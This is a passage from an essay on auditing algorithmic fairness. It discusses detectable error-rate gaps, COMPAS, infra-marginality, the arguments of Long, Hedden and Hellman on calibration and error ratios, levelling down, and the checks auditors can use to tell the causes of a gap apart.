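Here n is the number of people with the outcome in the smallest group, and p is an assumed rate of 30%. When n is 12, the smallest detectable gap is 52 percentage points.

| Characteristic | Average gap | People with the outcome in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
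| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 10 points | 112 | 17 points | 16 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security, but it was significant for fewer diseases because the smallest racial group had so few cases. The gap by age was never significant, but this doesn't show that the model was fair to patients of all ages, because the audit would probably have missed a gap much smaller than 33 points. Roy and colleagues recommend printing the smallest detectable gap next to each result, so that when an audit finds no gap, readers can tell whether it could have detected one.

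The formula is only a rough guide. Roy and colleagues counted 12 of the 15 characteristics as having gaps too small to detect reliably, yet seven of those 12, including disability, had significant gaps for all 16 diseases. The tests combined three simulated sets of patients and also counted gaps in false-positive rates, which may explain why they found more significant gaps than the formula predicted. The paper also gives inconsistent estimates of the chance of detecting a five-point gap with about 8,000 people per group, 80% in the text and 73% in the table.

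The largest gaps were between groups defined by combinations of characteristics, but the evidence for these gaps was also the weakest. When Roy and colleagues divided patients by both race and insurance, the average gap was 70 points, but the smallest group had only about three people with the outcome. The formula gives a smallest detectable gap of 102 points, which is more than the maximum possible gap of 100. The researchers had not set a minimum group size in advance, so they ran no significance tests on the combinations and did not count these gaps as findings.

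## Whether unequal error rates show unfairness

Even a well-measured gap in the rate of the harmful error can be interpreted in more than one way. ProPublica took the gap in COMPAS's false-positive rates as a sign of bias. Several statisticians and philosophers reply that a perfectly fair tool would also produce such gaps.

### The argument that the gap is unfair

For detention before trial, the argument goes like this:

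1. Detention harms a defendant who would not have reoffended, and nothing that defendant would have done justifies the harm.
2. A group's false-positive rate is the chance that a court using the tool will detain such a defendant from that group.
3. People who are equal in whatever would justify a harm should face the same chance of it, regardless of race or sex.
4. If the false-positive rates differ, the policy is therefore unfair to the group with the higher rate.

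The premise about harm holds for detention but not for milder actions. A false positive in diabetes screening leads to an unnecessary blood test, which most people would accept for the chance of catching the disease early.

The premise about equal chances has defenders. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that a decision rule is unfair when people who are alike in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm. But what justifies detention? If it is what defendants will go on to do, then everyone who would not reoffend is alike, and their false-positive rates should match. If it is the evidence the court has about them, then people with the same estimated risk are alike, and the court should apply the same threshold to all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that both sides of the COMPAS dispute can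 claim to treat like cases alike. (The entry also defines the false-positive rate with the wrong denominator, everyone flagged, which gives the false discovery rate.)

The premise that the rate measures a defendant's chance of wrongful detention has drawn the most criticism.

### One threshold can produce unequal rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group. Suppose a tool estimates risk perfectly, so 20% of the people it scores at 20% reoffend, as do 60% of those it scores at 60%. A court detains everyone whose risk is above 50%.

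| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk, released | 500 | 800 |
| People at 60% risk, detained | 500 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Detained, would not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| False-negative rate | 25% | 57.1% |

The court treats any two people with the same risk identically, yet group A's false-positive rate is three times group B's. Written out for a threshold t,

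false-positive rate = Σ<sub>s ≥ t</sub> n(s) × (1 − r(s)) ÷ Σ<sub>all s</sub> n(s) × (1 − r(s))

where n(s) is the number of people in the group with score s and r(s) is the share of them who reoffend. Both t and r(s) are the same for the two groups here. Only n(s) differs.

To lower group A's false-positive rate to 11.1%, the court would have to release 333 people at 60% risk, about 200 of whom would reoffend. To raise group B's rate to 33.3%, it would have to detain 200 people at 20% risk.

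Whether a court holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people close to the threshold. An error rate also counts people far from the threshold, so it can differ between groups even when the standard is the same. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) expanded the paper under the same title and added an example from medicine. They used survey data on about 15,000 US adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race, then applied a recommended screening threshold of 1.5% to everyone. The false-positive rate was 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans, because a larger share of Asian Americans have a risk above 1.5%. Closing that gap would mean testing white Americans whose risk is too low to justify it, or not testing Asian Americans whose risk is high enough.

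They also prove that such gaps are normal. If the best threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, then for almost every set of risk distributions, any policy that makes the best decision for each person will produce unequal false-positive rates. "Almost every" is a technical term here. Some distributions balance exactly, but a tiny change in one of them destroys the balance.

The objection is strong when the scores are good estimates of risk and the same threshold suits both groups. It is weaker when developers have left out useful information. A group's average risk equals its base rate whatever information the model uses, but the spread of scores around that average depends on that information, which developers partly choose.

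### Adding people who are easily cleared

The false-positive rate can also fall without anyone being better off. In the earlier court example, scoring 800 more harmless people cut the rate from 10% to 5%, but the same 80 people stayed in jail.

Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest how this could happen. Prosecutors start enforcing minor drug laws mainly against Black people. Those newly arrested are at low risk of violence, so judges release them before trial, and the false-positive rate for Black defendants drops. The 800 extra people are worse off because each now has an arrest record. If prosecutors later ended the policy, the rate would return to 10%, and an auditor might report that the court had become less fair.

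The example is a problem for the premise that the false-positive rate measures a defendant's chance of wrongful detention. Adding 800 low-risk people to the pool does not make a defendant whom the tool scores at 60% any less likely to be wrongfully detained. The rate is an average over everyone in the pool who would not reoffend, and few of them may resemble any particular defendant.

### Whether anyone has reason to prefer the other group

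Long makes a related argument with an example about grading. An instructor marks papers from two class sections, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. When the instructor gives a B, that grade is correct 80% of the time in both sections.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
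| False-positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Long considers Filbert, a student in section 2 who wrote an A paper and got a B. Filbert complains that students who wrote A papers were four times as likely to get the wrong grade in section 2 as in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because a B there was just as likely to be wrong. Long argues that if a gap in error rates gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody has a fairness complaint based on it, and the gap alone can't make the procedure unfair.

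Filbert's complaint fails if his paper would have received the same grade in either section. But that doesn't follow from a B being equally reliable in both sections. The instructor also gives a B to 80% of the true B papers in each section, so the sections differ only in how often an A paper gets a B. If the instructor judged only the papers themselves, the A papers in section 2 must have looked weaker than those in section 1. If they looked just as good, the instructor was harsher on section 2, perhaps because of its reputation, and Filbert is right to complain.

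Social groups also differ from class sections because membership can change a person's record. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a Black defendant might have had fewer arrests and a lower score if he had been white, so he has a reason to prefer the other group. Long accepts that biased policing is a serious problem for COMPAS but classifies it as miscalibration, because the score predicts rearrest and judges treat it as a prediction of crime.

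Long also argues that equal false-positive rates would sometimes require absurd decisions. Suppose a city used COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false-positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk got cash. An auditor could compare false-negative rates instead, because cash is assistive, but the same problem would arise. COMPAS's false-negative rate was higher for white defendants, so equalising it would again favour a white defendant over a Black defendant at the same risk.

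### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that a fair system can have unequal error rates across groups even when their base rates are equal. He considers eleven statistical criteria and concludes that none of them, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness, because a "manifestly fair and uniquely optimal" algorithm can violate all the others at once.

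In a version of his coin-flip example with invented numbers, there are 100 people in each of two rooms, and each person has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 40 at 95%, 60 at 20% | 50 at 60%, 50 at 40% |
| Expected heads | 50 | 50 |
| Predicted heads | 40 | 50 |
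| False-positive rate | 4% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 24% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 5% | 40% |
| Total error rate | 14% | 40% |

Every rate differs between the rooms, but nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in. It is hard to see how the algorithm could be unfair to the people in room B.

Hedden's conclusion applies only to predictions, not to the decisions people base on them. He allows that a gap in error rates may be prima facie evidence of unfairness, but his example shows that it can't be proof.

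*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden whose central claim is that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. In an audit, it matters a great deal that a coin's label states that coin's own chance, while a risk score comes from the records of other people who seem similar. A coin labelled near 50% is hard to predict. But if a model gives everyone in one group a score near 50%, their lives may be hard to predict, or the developer may have collected too little about them.

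### Calibration as a rival standard

Long and Hedden both rate calibration above equal error rates. Long argues that a miscalibrated score amounts to a different threshold for each group. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, and judges detain everyone who scores 8. Detaining a white defendant then has a 20% chance of being a mistake, and detaining a Black defendant has a 40% chance. This harm doesn't depend on either group's base rate.

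But calibration is too weak to be the only test. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare it with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. Suppose 1,000 people live in an area where 20% of borrowers default, and a bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 15%. If the bank used income and credit history, it would find that 600 residents have a risk of 8% and 400 have a risk of 38%. It would refuse those 400, including 248 of the 800 residents who would have repaid, a false-positive rate of 31%. If it looks only at the neighbourhood, it scores everyone at 20% and refuses them all. The score is perfectly calibrated and the threshold is the same as everywhere else, but the false-positive rate is 100%.

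Comparing false-positive rates would expose this bank, but the same trick can also remove a gap in those rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County and set a threshold of 25%. Black defendants had the higher false-positive rate, although the estimates ranked them about as well as they ranked white defendants (AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75). They then blurred the estimates for Black defendants by replacing high and low scores with averages. This moved more people toward the group's average, which was below the threshold, so fewer were above it, and those who were above it were no longer the riskiest. The false-positive rates matched once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

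Philosophers also disagree about what calibration achieves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu argues that a score calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, can't be calibrated for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate. So the claim that a score "means the same thing" for everyone is false.

### The balance between two kinds of mistake

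In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) objects that calibration concerns what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. In one of her examples, a doctor thinks a baby who may have been near a bat is very unlikely to have rabies, but recommends the injections anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. To decide, the doctor has to weigh the two possible mistakes as well as know the probability of rabies.

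Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, and airport security does roughly the opposite. It would plainly be unfair to apply the courts' ratio to white people and the airport's to Black people. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which looks like the same kind of unfairness.

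She concedes that the appearance is misleading. The balance between mistakes should be the same for people with the same evidence about them, but an error rate averages over everyone in a group, whatever the evidence. In the two-group example with a single 50% threshold, the ratio is 1.33 for group A and 0.19 for group B, even though the court weighs mistakes the same way for both.

Hellman still thinks an unequal ratio is worth investigating, for two reasons. First, the data may be wrong, especially if they come from institutions with a history of mistreating the group, and the size of the disparity helps justify the expense of better data. Second, even accurate data may reflect an earlier injustice. If people who suffered child abuse are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them uses one wrong to justify another, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

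This is a convincing account of when to look harder, and it explains why a gap between Black and white defendants deserves more suspicion than a gap between two random class sections. The ratio itself is less useful, and an auditor also needs the two rates. If one group has rates of 10% and 20% and another has 30% and 60%, both ratios are 0.5, although each error rate is three times as high in the second group.

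### Who bears the cost of the policy

Someone who accepts everything Corbett-Davies and Goel say about thresholds can still object to how a policy distributes harm. In the two-group example, the court wrongly detains 200 people from group A and 80 from group B. Each decision may be reasonable given the evidence, but group A suffers more than twice as many wrongful detentions for the sake of public safety.

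This objection is strongest when flagging harms the person flagged and benefits other people, as when a defendant is wrongly detained and gets nothing in return. In diabetes screening, by contrast, the person who takes an unnecessary test is also the one who might have had the disease, so a higher false-positive rate comes with a higher chance of being helped.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the benefits of detention also fall unevenly. Victims of violent crime usually know the offender, so a community with more high-risk defendants may gain more from detaining them. Hellman answers a similar argument by separating fairness to the people scored from the effect on their racial group as a whole. That seems right for defendants in jail, because their neighbours' safety doesn't compensate them.

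Long allows that the rate can matter in another way. If a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further false positive may do more damage to families and local life than it would elsewhere. That extra harm could justify a higher threshold for the group's members. An auditor would have to show the harm, since the gap in error rates would not itself justify the higher threshold.

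A court can also reduce the burden without changing anyone's threshold. If it replaced detention with text-message reminders and supervision for most of those flagged, group A would still have the higher false-positive rate, but false positives would do far less harm.

### Measuring a gap and forcing it to zero

Eliminating a gap in error rates changes how people are treated, which reporting the gap does not, so it needs a separate justification. A 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups did not pass.

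Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated how equalising false-positive rates could change detention decisions in Broward County. If the best detention threshold for everyone were 25%, equal rates would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but its discussion makes the direction clear.) The court would detain white defendants it would otherwise release and release Black defendants it considered dangerous. Both groups could end up worse off, because any victims of the released defendants would often come from those defendants' own communities.

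Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue that fairness measures are particularly vulnerable to this, because a method that enforces one can satisfy the formula without producing the fair outcome that motivated it, and can harm the people it was meant to protect.

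Lending is one of their examples, since a loan helps a borrower who can repay and hurts one who can't. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants in a group would repay, and the lender approves 300 of those 500, compared with 80% of good borrowers in other groups. To reach 80%, it lowers the group's cut-off and makes 200 more loans, half of which default. Equal opportunity now holds, and 100 more creditworthy people have loans, but another 100 people in the same group have debts they can't pay and damaged credit records. With better information about the applicants, the lender might have approved the 100 who could repay without also lending to the 100 who couldn't.

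Enforcing a fairness definition can lead to a worse result even by the standards of people who disagree about the goal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a million applicants to a college with places for a quarter of them, and imposed five formal fairness definitions, including a causal version of equalized odds. In every case, the college could have admitted a class that was both more diverse and better prepared if it had ignored the definition. Because the applicants were simulated, the size of the loss is weak evidence about real colleges.

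### Levelling down

Enforcement can also lead to levelling down, as in the earlier case of a model that closes a gap by missing more cancers. Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish between measures, which describe a disparity, and methods, which change a model to reduce it. A method can improve results for the worse-served group, worsen them for the better-served group, or do both. It levels down only if the better-served group's loss isn't needed for anyone else's gain.

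Suppose a cancer-screening model serves two groups, each with 100 people who have cancer.

| | Found in group A | Found in group B | Gap | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Group A lowered | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Both moved to the middle | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Group B raised | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Minimum of 85 in each group | 90 | 85 | 5 | 25 |

An auditor who looked only at the gap couldn't tell the three middle rows apart, although missed cancers range from 20 to 60.

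Standard methods often close a gap by moving both groups' thresholds part of the way, because they look for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality. A small move away from the most accurate threshold reduces accuracy only a little, and a large move reduces it much more. But moving both groups leaves ten people in group A with undetected cancers for no medical reason.

A loss to the better-served group is levelling down only if it helps no one else. Los Angeles had 150 places on its support programme, so giving one to a member of an under-served group meant taking it from someone else. A screening model can usually flag more patients in one group without flagging fewer in another, unless the hospital is short of follow-up appointments.

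Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints, which they call levelling up. The operator sets the worst acceptable rate for any group, such as a recall of 85%, and improves the rate for every group that falls short. Groups already above the minimum keep their current rates. In the table, this leaves a gap of five but misses 15 fewer cancers than moving both groups to the middle. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and finding more cancers in group B will probably mean more false alarms there.

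### What an auditor can infer from a gap

A gap in the rate of the harmful error shows that, among people with the same recorded outcome, the model made that error more often for one group at the threshold in use. The gap can have different causes. Weerts and colleagues, building on earlier work, separate technical bias, which the model introduces, from measurement bias in the data and from inequalities in people's lives that existed before the data was collected. An auditor can't distinguish these causes from the rates alone, but further checks can narrow the possibilities.

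| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The scores overstate one group's risk | Calibration, especially near the threshold | At the same score, fewer people in that group have the outcome |
| Risk is spread differently | Score distributions | The gap disappears when the auditor gives both groups the same mix of scores |
| The model has poor information about one group | AUC within each group, and a test with additional records | The group's AUC is lower, and the additional records raise it |
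| The labels are biased | An independent measure of the outcome | The recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group |

The calibration check can reveal unfairness unrelated to error rates. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. A woman with a 7 was roughly as risky as a man with a 5, so a judge who applied one cut-off to both held women to a stricter standard. Leaving group membership out of a model can cause the same score to mean different risks for different groups. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues removed race from their diabetes model, a nominal threshold of 1.5% amounted to a threshold of 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients.

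To check whether different score distributions explain a gap in error rates, the auditor can reweight one group to match the other. In the two-group example, if group B is reweighted to have half its members at each risk level, like group A, its false-positive rate rises from 11.1% to 33.3%. This matches group A's rate, so the difference in mix explains the whole gap. If part of a gap remains after reweighting at a common threshold, people with the same score must have different outcome rates in the two groups, which is a difference in calibration.

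An error-rate gap that comes from the mix still needs the check on information, because the redlining bank would pass both the calibration and reweighting tests. Lazar and Stone, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. An auditor can look for such a model by asking which available records the developer left out.

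The labels are the hardest part to check, because calibration and AUC are both calculated from them. A score can be perfectly calibrated to rearrest and still overstate how often one group commits crimes.

If the scores are calibrated and based on good information, and the labels are reliable, the gap in error rates probably reflects a real difference in risk. The auditor then has no evidence that the model applies a harsher standard to one group, though the agency may still have to defend placing so much of the burden on that group. Equal error rates don't show that a model is fair either, because adding low-risk people to a group or making its scores less precise can produce them. From ProPublica's counts alone, an auditor could report that, among defendants with no new offence on record, COMPAS flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones. The auditor would need to check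 the calibration, information and labels before concluding that the tool was biased.
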